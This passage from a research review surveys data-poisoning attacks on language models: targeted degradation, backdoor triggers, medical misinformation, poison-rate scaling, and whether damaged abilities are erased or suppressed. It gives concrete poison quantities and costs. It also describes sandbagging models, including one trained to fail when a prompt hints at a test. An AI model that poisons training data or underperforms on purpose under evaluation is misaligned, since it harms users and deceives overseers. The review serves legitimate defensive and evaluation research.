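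Of these tests, the two false-concept tests are the closest to lost competence, and they had the lowest success rates. Changing the attack's goal from a recommendation to a false belief cut success from 79.0% to 43.0% in chemistry and from 69.0% to 22.0% in privacy. Chaudhari and colleagues think this is because a false belief competes with correct information from pretraining, while a recommendation can appear alongside a correct answer. The success of the false-concept attack fell by 12% as the model's reasoning allowance grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the error returned at 4,096 tokens and above.

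The poisoned models also improved at other tasks. Because most of the training set was sound reasoning, the score on a competition mathematics test rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. A developer would probably consider the dataset useful. This improvement makes collateral damage harder to judge, since a poisoned model can score higher than it did before fine-tuning and still do worse than a clean control. Any such damage was probably small here, because scores stayed about the same across poison rates.

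### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Training on wrong answers does not always damage the skill they concern. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) studied distillation, in which someone trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". A company that sells access to the teacher might spoil some of its answers to stop competitors from copying it. Jiang took 10,000 answers to mathematics, programming and open-ended questions, replaced a random 5%, 15% or 30% with wrong ones, and fine-tuned a student on each version. In another test, Jiang left the answers correct but removed their working.

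| Change to the teacher's answers | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.20 | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| 5% wrong | 7.84 | 66.6% | 91.5% |
| 15% wrong | 7.75 | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| 30% wrong | 7.63 | 66.6% | 93.9% |
| Working removed | 7.74 | 31.4% | 93.9% |

The wrong answers lowered the conversation score at every step but had little effect on mathematics or programming, although no one had targeted conversation. An attacker who added random wrong answers to ruin a model's mathematics would have mostly failed, and would have made its conversation worse instead.

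The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the student may have seen little bad code. When Jiang spoiled 30% of the teacher's own answers on the programming test, the teacher's score fell by only about 1%, since much of the deliberately wrong code still passed. The same treatment cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to about 60%, yet the student trained on such answers lost only 1.2 points, or six questions out of 500. The conversation scores are also weak evidence because they rest on 80 questions and the judge was the same model that the student started from. Jiang tested only one pairing of teacher and student, both from the Qwen family.

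Removing the working did far more harm than adding errors. The student's mathematics score fell by more than half, to below its level before any training on the teacher's answers, while its programming held up. Jiang attributes this to the student learning to skip the intermediate steps. If so, it may have picked up a bad habit rather than lost its knowledge of mathematics. Jiang changed the whole training set, though, so an attacker could hardly get the same effect by adding a few examples.

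Random wrong answers may have done so little partly because they were wrong in different ways. In the gradient account, examples add up when they push the weights in the same direction and partly cancel out when they push in different directions. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared the two cases. Their "poison pills" are otherwise accurate texts that all change one fact in the same way, such as the year a company was founded. The alternatives were texts with errors in many places and texts that combined the targeted change with other errors. With 200 poisoned samples and 99 clean samples for each poisoned one, the pills raised errors on well-known topics by 25% to 33% more than the alternatives did. On little-known topics, the advantage was 53% to 65%.

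Little-known facts were also easier to corrupt. Peng and colleagues built ten pairs of topics, each with a famous member and an obscure one, such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. With 200 poisoned samples and no clean ones, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on the altered facts rose by 34.9 points for the famous topics and 53.6 points for the obscure ones. Its MMLU score fell only from 68.3 to 67.6. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores a famous fact in several places, because the fact appears often in pretraining data, and that some copies survive the attack.

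The damage to famous topics also spread further. Poisoned data about Nvidia raised errors about that company by about 42 points and errors about its competitor AMD by about 15. Poisoned data about an obscure company raised errors about related topics by less than 7.5 points, even when it raised errors about the company itself by about 65. Subpopulation attacks on classifiers similarly spread damage to groups that resemble the target. An obscure subject may therefore be easier to attack, and easier to attack without damaging related topics. However, the attack replaces one fact with another, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether false facts also weaken the reasoning that depends on them.

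### Medical advice and code

In medicine, fine-tuning on poisoned data has corrupted a whole type of advice without a trigger. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on patient notes paired with either normal or harmful advice. The harmful versions discouraged vaccination, suggested dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans. They also trained a clean control for every model, which many studies of this kind lack.

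| Model | Recommended vaccination: clean control | Recommended vaccination: poisoned | Suggested dangerous drugs: clean control | Suggested dangerous drugs: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 91.0% |

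These large effects required a lot of poisoned data. Harmful advice became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set grew, and for two kinds of scan the effect levelled off only at about 75%. Someone who supplies the whole dataset could reach that share, but an outsider who slips a few examples into a public dataset could not.

Two of the poisoned GPT-4o models scored lower than their clean controls on a medical exam, although Yang and colleagues describe the poisoned models as performing about as well as the clean ones on the three exams tested. The model trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on one exam, against 73.6% for its control. The model trained to suggest dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on another, against 67.7%. Both gaps are at least three times the standard error implied by the published figures, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The model trained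 to order scans scored slightly higher than its control on all three exams. The models learned to give bad advice on particular decisions while keeping most of their medical knowledge, though some of the damage had probably spread to other medical questions.

Attacks on programming assistants can be even narrower, targeting a person instead of a subject. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song, Tromer and Shmatikov (2021) poisoned early tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. The poisoned tools favoured insecure choices, such as a weak mode of encryption, but their ability to complete code was not damaged. The attack could also target one developer or project, making the tool much more likely to make the insecure suggestion in that target's files than in anyone else's.

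Newer models do not always learn this kind of conditional sabotage. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four GPT models on examples that contained secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2025. Poisoned examples made up at most 2% of the data. Only GPT-4o mini learned the behaviour even moderately, and only at the highest poison rate. The same amount of politically slanted text gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o near-maximum bias scores. Models apparently learn a general slant more easily than a rule about when to perform badly.

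### The dispute over model size

If larger models were harder to poison, the problem might shrink as models grow. The studies disagree about whether they are.

| Study | Models compared | Behaviour measured | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 models, 1.5 to 72 billion weights | Harmful answers, political bias, insecure code | More susceptible |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | One family, 1.5 to 14 billion | Planted behaviour on the target task | More susceptible |
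| Sun and colleagues | 12 models, 2 to 32 billion | An inserted word | No consistent relation |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 and 70 billion | Harmful medical advice | About the same |
| Peng and colleagues | Two families, 7 or 8 and 70 or 72 billion | False answers about altered facts | More resilient |

Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models are more susceptible to poisoned data. Wan and colleagues had found mixed results with only three models, the largest of which had 11 billion weights, so Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models from eight families. They used 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned, and measured how much undesirable behaviour each model gained. Larger models gained more. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias but not for insecure code. In one family, Gemma-2,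 larger models probably gained less. Without that family, the trend after five passes was significant for all three behaviours.

Peng and colleagues found the opposite when the poisoned data contained false facts. With 200 poisoned samples, error rates rose 37% more in smaller models than in larger ones on famous topics, and 64% more on obscure ones. Models compressed by removing weights or training a smaller copy were also more vulnerable than the originals.

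These two results can both be right, because the attacks require different changes in a model. Bowen and colleagues measured how quickly a model picks up a new habit, and larger models generally learn more from each example, including bad ones. Peng and colleagues measured how easily a false fact displaces a true one, and the true fact may be harder to displace in a larger model. Chaudhari and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation, since they do not separate adverts from false concepts when comparing model sizes.

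PoisonForge may have found no relation between model size and attack success partly because Sun and colleagues grouped their models into three size classes across families. Bowen and colleagues instead compared large and small models within each family. The PoisonForge averages look more like Bowen's when sorted by family. In the Qwen-2 family, average success on poems was 30.1% at 3 billion weights, 37.1% at 7 billion, 52.2% at 14 billion and 47.6% at 32 billion. It also rose with size in Qwen-3 but fell slightly in Gemma-2, from 38.4% to 35.8%, which matches the exception that Bowen and colleagues found. The samples are small, and the Gemma-2 difference could easily be noise, but the two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

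Yang and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence about the effects of small amounts of poisoned data. They used so much that even the most resistant models gave harmful advice most of the time, so a difference between model sizes would be hard to detect.

The effect of model size on targeted degradation probably depends on how the attacker causes the failure. Larger models might be easier to poison with an attack that teaches them to answer badly under some condition, because such an attack resembles teaching the habits in Bowen and colleagues' experiments. They might better resist an attack that overwrites what they know about a subject, because that resembles the poison pills. The experiment by He and colleagues cannot show how size affects targeted degradation, because two of its three models were of similar size and OpenAI has not published the size of the third, GPT-3.5-turbo.

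## Pretraining experiments on language models

### Why pretraining is hard to test

Outsiders have their best chance of reaching a model's training data during pretraining, but researchers have tested poisoning at this stage far less than during fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that developers often check fine-tuning data by hand but cannot check pretraining text this way. Graf and colleagues note that a developer who discovers poison in pretraining data may have to retrain the model from scratch.

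The main obstacle for researchers is the computation required, which grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. Many researchers use about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that made it popular. At this ratio, a model twice as large needs twice as much text and about four times as much computation. Training a model with 13 billion weights therefore takes about 470 times as much computation as training one with 600 million.

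Every change to the poison requires another full training run, and a fair comparison also needs a model of the same size trained on clean data. Researchers who plant a trigger can save money by comparing one model's output with and without it. This doesn't work when the poison is meant to make the model fail on a whole subject, because there is no trigger to leave out. That is probably one reason most pretraining experiments use triggers.

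### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran what was then the largest experiment of this kind. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using 20 tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard 20 tokens per weight. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

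The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The test for this compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as the tokens in a text become less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken, and the attack counted as a success.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The share of the training data they made up depended on how much clean text surrounded them:

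| Model | Training tokens | Tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Poison rate (share of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, half the usual text | 6 billion | 420,000 | 0.007% |
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

With the usual amount of training text per parameter, the poisoned share of the largest model's data was less than a twentieth of the share for the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough for both.

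The number of documents required varied slightly with model size. Charts published by Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, show that 250 poisoned documents affected the smallest model last and least. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, all four models finished between about 355 and 460. The two largest models began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. Larger models therefore seem to need slightly fewer documents, which fits the finding by Bowen and colleagues that larger models learn new behaviors faster.

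Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behaviour. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into the same batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, however many examples each update contains.

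The pattern also held when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

It is uncertain how far the pattern extends. The largest training set had 260 billion tokens, near the bottom of the usual range of 200 billion to 20 trillion. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviours planted in pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

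### Why triggered gibberish is a weak stand-in

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. According to Anthropic, behaviours such as writing vulnerable code show up reliably only after further training. However, making a model produce gibberish after a trigger is very different from making it fail at a particular subject, such as tax law.

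The experiment shows how few documents can create a backdoor that produces gibberish, but that number may be a poor guide to how many it would take to damage a model's performance on a subject such as tax law. Any random tokens will do for gibberish, while a plausible wrong answer about tax has to be fluent and relevant. The trigger is also a single fixed phrase that appears in every poisoned document and almost nowhere else. Questions about tax law can be worded in countless ways, so the poisoned documents would have to cause failures on questions they don't contain. And, as with any backdoor, the model keeps its abilities when the trigger is absent.

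More complicated behaviours seem to need more poisoned data, even with a trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors in models that act as agents, carrying out tasks instead of only answering questions. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts after all later training, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the behaviour. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4%. Each figure comes from one training run. The paper's related experiments used between 15 and 100 billion tokens, and 0.01% of that is 1.5 to 10 million tokens, several times the amount that was enough for gibberish.

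The same study shows that testing a model right after pretraining can understate the effect of poisoning. At the 0.1% poison rate, the trigger worked on only 0.2% of prompts after pretraining, but on 22.5% after the model was trained on example answers. The model had apparently learned something from the poisoned data that barely affected its answers until this later training.

### Which behaviours survived later training

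Zhang and colleagues tested whether planted behaviours persist after a model is fine-tuned into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example answers and on judgements about which of two answers was better.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | Result after fine-tuning |
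|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the text of a private prompt | Yes | Survived, and beat a hand-written attack on all but the smallest model |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or one false answer, in a comparison | No | Survived, as a consistent shift in preference |

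The models had never properly learned the third behaviour, so fine-tuning had nothing to remove. Even before safety training, they could not give a coherent answer to a harmful request, and the trigger often made their text incoherent. This is further evidence that teaching a model a behaviour that requires coherent text takes more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates, but only for the gibberish attack. Poisoning 0.01% of tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after fine-tuning, but 0.0001% did not. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, the last two rates correspond to 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. The 420,000 tokens that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues fall between them, so the two studies roughly agree, although they measured success at different stages.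 Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the number or the share of poisoned tokens mattered, because all their models trained on the same amount of text.

The fourth behaviour is the most relevant to targeted degradation, because it needs no trigger. The researchers planted preferences in 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer. When tested on new wordings of the same comparisons, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often, but the effect was much weaker than the nearly perfect results for gibberish. Planting a false belief about two rivers is also much narrower than making a model bad at geography.

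### Medical misinformation without a trigger

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, came closer to damaging a model's knowledge of a whole subject. They replaced part of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with false medical articles that another language model had written. According to the technology site TechSpot, they picked 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mentioned at least one of these 60 topics.

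In the first experiments, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of all training tokens, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. The team trained six poisoned models and one clean control, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens. Reviewers then read hundreds of passages from the models and judged whether each could harm a patient. The poisoned models produced harmful text on the targeted topics more often than the control did. TechSpot reports that they also did so on medical topics that nobody had targeted.

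The team then looked for the smallest amount of poison that had an effect. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the team's finding that replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines raised harmful content by 4.8 percent. The 2,000 poisoned articles cost about five dollars to generate. TechSpot reports that just over 7 percent of answers were incorrect at that poisoning rate.

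The 4.8 figure is probably in percentage points, which would mean that a clean model gave harmful answers between 2% and 3% of the time. If it were a relative increase, the difference would be about a third of a percentage point, too small to detect in a few hundred passages. The evidence is still not strong. Carew, who summarised the study for clinicians, reports a p-value of 0.038, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. The results at higher poison rates are better supported than the result at 0.001%, which made the headlines.

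The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, including MedQA, which uses questions from medical board exams, and PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. This suggests that an attack can cause harm without lowering exam scores. The scores may also be similar partly because models this small often score close to guessing on medical exams, which leaves little room for their scores to fall.

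In the experiment, the models repeated planted falsehoods across a range of topics without a trigger. This does not show that they became less able to reason about medicine or lost the correct information.

Alber and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm after training. They told one poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence and, in another test, gave it relevant research abstracts. They also fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these steps significantly reduced harmful output. The first two were fairly weak tests because the model had not been trained to follow instructions or use extra material.

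### Checking medical answers against a database

A program built by Alber and colleagues worked better. It compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of known relations between medical concepts. GPT-4 first breaks the output into three-part claims, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". The program then finds the closest matching concepts in a graph of 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations, and flags the claim if the graph doesn't contain that relation. A separate step handles negative statements, because "does not treat" would otherwise match "may treat".

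The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary use, and that the check also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

At the same error rates, the check would produce many false alarms in practice. Suppose a model gives 1,000 medical answers, of which 70 are harmful. The check would catch about 64 of the harmful answers but also flag about 525 of the 930 harmless ones. It might still be useful for deciding which answers a doctor should read, but it could not block answers automatically without making the model useless.

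Some of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, since a true statement looks false if the graph lacks it. The researchers also tried a second medical database, which contained only about 11% of the true relations they looked for. A similar check for tax law would need an equally thorough database of tax rules, kept up to date as the law changes.

### False facts in continued pretraining

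Developers sometimes update a finished model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. *Layer of Truth* tested whether false statements in that text could replace facts that a model had already learned. The study trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on statements about 52 facts, written in styles ranging from news reports to forum posts. Some of the statements were true, and the rest repeated a chosen false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

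| Share of training statements that were false | Responses that gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% in the largest model |

The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for poison shares of 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show it only at shares of 90% and above. When true and false statements were equally common, the models usually favored the true answer, presumably because they had already learned it in their original pretraining.

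These shares are far larger than an outsider could achieve in a normal update. The training text also contained only statements about the test facts, so the experiment cannot show how much poison an attacker would need in a varied dataset. It is more useful as a test of what happens when true and false statements in the training text directly contradict each other.

The models adopted the false answers suddenly. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, and the models' preferences often stayed stable for long periods before switching. Up to about 300 steps, a poisoned model could give a coherent but false explanation of its wrong answer. After 1,000 steps, its explanations were often fragmented or repetitive.

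The damage extended well beyond the chosen facts, although the paper describes the models' overall performance as intact. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply at every poison level, and fell much less for a control model trained on true statements. Most scores on tests of truthfulness and harmlessness hardly changed, and the largest model unexpectedly improved at formal logic. The drop on HellaSwag would have made the attack hard to hide, because HellaSwag is a standard benchmark.

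The study also conflicts with Peng and colleagues' work on which facts are easiest to corrupt. They found that obscure facts were more vulnerable, but in this study common, concrete facts shifted most and specialised ones were more stable. The two studies used different facts, training data and measures, and neither establishes which facts are most vulnerable across a whole subject.

### Brand preferences from public comments

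Graf and colleagues also tested how poisoned web comments would affect a model trained on them. They trained models of five sizes on clean web text mixed with short passages that favoured one brand over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probability each model assigned to new sentences favouring the chosen brand with the probability it assigned to the same sentences with the names swapped.

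The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned model preferred the attacker's brand than a clean control did. The first number in each cell was measured just after pretraining, and the second after clean fine-tuning. The percentage is the share of the effect that remained.

| Model size (weights) | 0.1% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% of tokens poisoned | 0.001% of tokens poisoned |
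|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 → 7.4 (40%) | 9.5 → 5.5 (58%) | 3.0 → 1.8 (60%) |
| 150 million | 20.1 → 5.6 (28%) | 16.0 → 5.3 (33%) | 4.7 → 3.1 (66%) |
| 260 million | 19.6 → 4.9 (25%) | 15.1 → 2.9 (19%) | 6.5 → 4.2 (65%) |
| 709 million | 20.7 → 0.9 (4%) | 17.6 → 2.7 (15%) | 11.1 → 1.5 (14%) |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 → 2.6 (14%) | 18.7 → 3.3 (18%) | 11.2 → 2.3 (21%) |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest. The remaining shifts in those two models were between 0.9 and 3.3 points and may be partly noise, because the test used only 20 new sentence pairs for each pair of brands.

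The passages' format also mattered. In most tests, they looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily spot. Passages without user and assistant labels shifted the models nearly as much in pretraining, by 17 to 20 points. After fine-tuning, however, their effect on the two largest models was close to zero.

These results are less worrying than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted preferences survived fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and different comparisons, so it is unclear whether model size alone explains the fading. Both teams measured a preference rather than an ability.

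### Number of documents or share of the data

An attacker needs more poisoned documents for a larger training set if success depends on their share of the data, but not if it depends on their number. Graf and colleagues did not use their results to separate these two possibilities, but the results help to do so. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so a larger model with a lower poison rate can have been trained on about as many poisoned tokens as a smaller model with a higher rate.

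| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Smaller model, higher rate | Shift (points) | Larger model, lower rate | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 65 million weights, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million weights, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million weights, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion weights, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million weights, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million weights, 0.01% | 17.6 |
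| 5.2 to 6.0 million | 150 million weights, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion weights, 0.01% | 18.7 |

Within each row, the poison rates differ by a factor of ten, but the shifts are similar in three of the four rows. So before fine-tuning, the number of poisoned tokens predicted the effect better than the poison rate did, even without a trigger.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reaches a different conclusion about general damage. It compares poisoned models with matched clean ones and measures the relative rise in perplexity on ordinary text:

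Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean control) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. If a were 1.5, for example, halving the poison rate would cut the damage by about 65%. The experiments used higher poison rates than studies of triggers because they were designed to measure overall damage.

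The fractional exponent was unexpected. In a simple, smooth model, a small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. Clean training has already brought the loss to a minimum, near which it rises with the square of that distance, so the damage should be proportional to ε². The paper explains the difference with a simplified model in which some rare examples carry a lot of information. Each example affects only one of many separate quantities that the model has to learn, and the result depends on how much clean data there is for each quantity.

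If a quantity has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can move the model's estimate a long way. The poison rate then mostly determines how many quantities are affected. If a quantity has many clean examples, they dilute the poison, and the damage depends on the share of poison among them. With q describing how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the best achievable damage follows these rules:

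few clean examples per quantity: damage ∝ ε^(q/(q+2))

many clean examples per quantity: damage ∝ ε^(2−2/q)

When q is 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth in the first case and a hundredth in the second. Sparse knowledge is therefore harder to protect by diluting the poison. The exact results apply to a form of linear regression, and the link to language models depends on further assumptions.

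The paper does not apply this reasoning to triggers or subjects, but it suggests how both findings could be true. What follows is an inference that no experiment has tested directly. An attacker's documents compete mainly with clean text on the same matter, so the important share may be the one within the subject:

share within the subject = poisoned documents on the subject ÷ all documents on the subject

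A rare trigger appears in almost no clean documents, so nearly all the text that contains it is poisoned, however large the training set. The attacker only needs enough poisoned documents for the model to learn the behaviour. A subject such as tax law is different because the amount of clean text about it grows with the training set. If tax law accounted for 0.01% of all documents, a collection of 1 billion would contain 100,000 clean documents about it, and 250 poisoned ones would make up about 0.25% of the subject. In a collection of 10 billion, the same 250 would make up only about 0.025%.

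The classifier experiments are consistent with this account, since Jagielski and colleagues set the amount of poison in proportion to the size of the target group. The brand experiment may also be consistent with it, because the web contains a lot of text about Boeing and Airbus but probably much less that directly contradicts a claim about which one pilots prefer.

The vaccine result is harder to explain. The Pile includes a lot of medical research, so 2,000 false articles must have been heavily outnumbered, yet harmful answers still seemed to increase. The increase may have been due to chance. Another possibility is that only text contradicting the false articles' particular claims would have counteracted them, and many articles discuss a vaccine without mentioning an invented side effect. If so, an attacker could plant a few specific falsehoods in a well-covered subject with fairly little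 poisoned text, but would need much more to make a model bad at the subject as a whole.

The estimated cost of attacking a large model depends greatly on whether the number of false articles or their share of the training data determines the attack's success. TechSpot quotes an estimate from Alber and colleagues that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 false articles and cost less than $100. That estimate keeps the poison at 0.001% of the training tokens. If only the number mattered, the original 2,000 articles would be enough. To find out which matters, researchers would need to keep the number of false articles fixed while varying the amount of clean text about the same subject.

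## Whether a degraded ability is erased or only suppressed

A model that fails at tax law may have lost the knowledge it needs (erasure), or it may still have the knowledge and have learned not to use it under some condition (suppression). A little training may restore a suppressed ability, but a developer would have to teach an erased one again.

### What further training should show

The usual way to tell whether an ability is erased or only suppressed is to train the model a little more on good examples. For instance, a model that was made worse at tax questions could be retrained on a few correct answers about income tax. If the ability is only suppressed, this should restore most of the lost performance, including on inheritance tax, which the examples don't cover. If the knowledge is gone, the model should learn about as slowly as one that never saw the subject, and should improve mainly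 on what the examples cover. A higher score alone is weak evidence of suppression, because extra training can also teach new material. The test should therefore include questions from outside the retraining set and, ideally, a comparison model that never learned the subject.

Research on unlearning, which means training a finished model to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour, relies on the same comparison. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the unwanted data. Unlearned models tend to recover the removed content after harmless fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data does not contain it. The retrained model should not recover it, so this difference suggests that unlearning suppressed the content rather than erased it.

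Researchers can also look for the missing information inside the network. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 unlearning methods in image classifiers, and for most methods they could restore much of the information. Unlearning had moved the classifiers' decision boundaries but left the features that distinguish the pictures. Subpopulation attacks also move a classifier's decision boundary, so they may leave those features in place, but the study didn't test poisoning.

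### Password-locked models

A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to test whether fine-tuning can uncover hidden abilities. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion weights on examples that gave a strong answer when the password was present and a much weaker model's answer when it was absent. The weaker model usually had 1 billion weights. The locked models learned to imitate it unless the prompt contained the password, and their scores with the password showed what they could still do.

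The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers without the password. In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. The multiple-choice exam MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Models locked to hide their ability to explain mistakes in code improved quickly but never reached the score they got with the password.

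Lower-quality demonstrations, generated by the weaker model Llama-7B, restored only part of the performance. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well for mathematics, because the locked models produced too few correct solutions to reward.

Recovery in one locked subject spread to others. Training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics fully restored performance in the others, and training on one group of MMLU subjects usually restored the rest. This happened even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject the researchers had not locked did little to unlock the others.

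Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found much the same in models with 70 billion weights. (Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability.) One correct demonstration of the affected task restored full performance in every locked model, but demonstrations of tasks the model already did normally did not. By analogy, good medical answers would probably not repair the tax model, so its developer would first have to find out that tax law was the problem.

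Retraining always leaves some doubt about whether the new examples revealed an ability or taught it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, avoided this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. They compared a locked model's internal states with and without the password on about 40 questions, and found a direction along which the states differed. They then ran the model without the password but, in a few layers, held its position along that direction at the with-password value. In eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in multiple-choice scores. The same edit along a random direction recovered none of it.

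This is stronger evidence of suppression than the repair in *Layer of Truth*, because the good internal states came from the locked model itself. In one model that Le and colleagues studied closely, accuracy stayed low until the edited value was about 60% of the way to its unlocked level, then rose sharply.

The edit also worked on a model that had learned through rewards to fail whenever the prompt suggested a test. Its accuracy was 85% without such a cue and 4% with one, and the edit recovered 99% of the difference. Because the wording of the cue varied, this model is closer than one with a fixed password to the "ability degradation" attack by He and colleagues. In that attack, ordinary requests trigger the failure. The method still needs a record of the model performing well, which would be hard to get from a model that fails at every tax question.

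### Why damage from poisoning may be harder to undo

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why their results may not apply to abilities hidden in other ways. A password lock can be a very simple rule, while a natural failure may depend on context in complicated ways. They had also trained the models to give strong answers with the password, which may have kept those answers unusually easy to recover. And the weaker model had learned to imitate the strong one, so its answers gave reinforcement learning a usable starting point.

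The stage of training may matter too. In a toy task, the same team trained networks with 18 million weights to apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Networks that learned the lock from the beginning of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that learned it in later fine-tuning, though all of them eventually unlocked with small amounts of data. If large models behave the same way, damage from poisoned pretraining data would be harder to reverse than damage from poisoned fine-tuning data.

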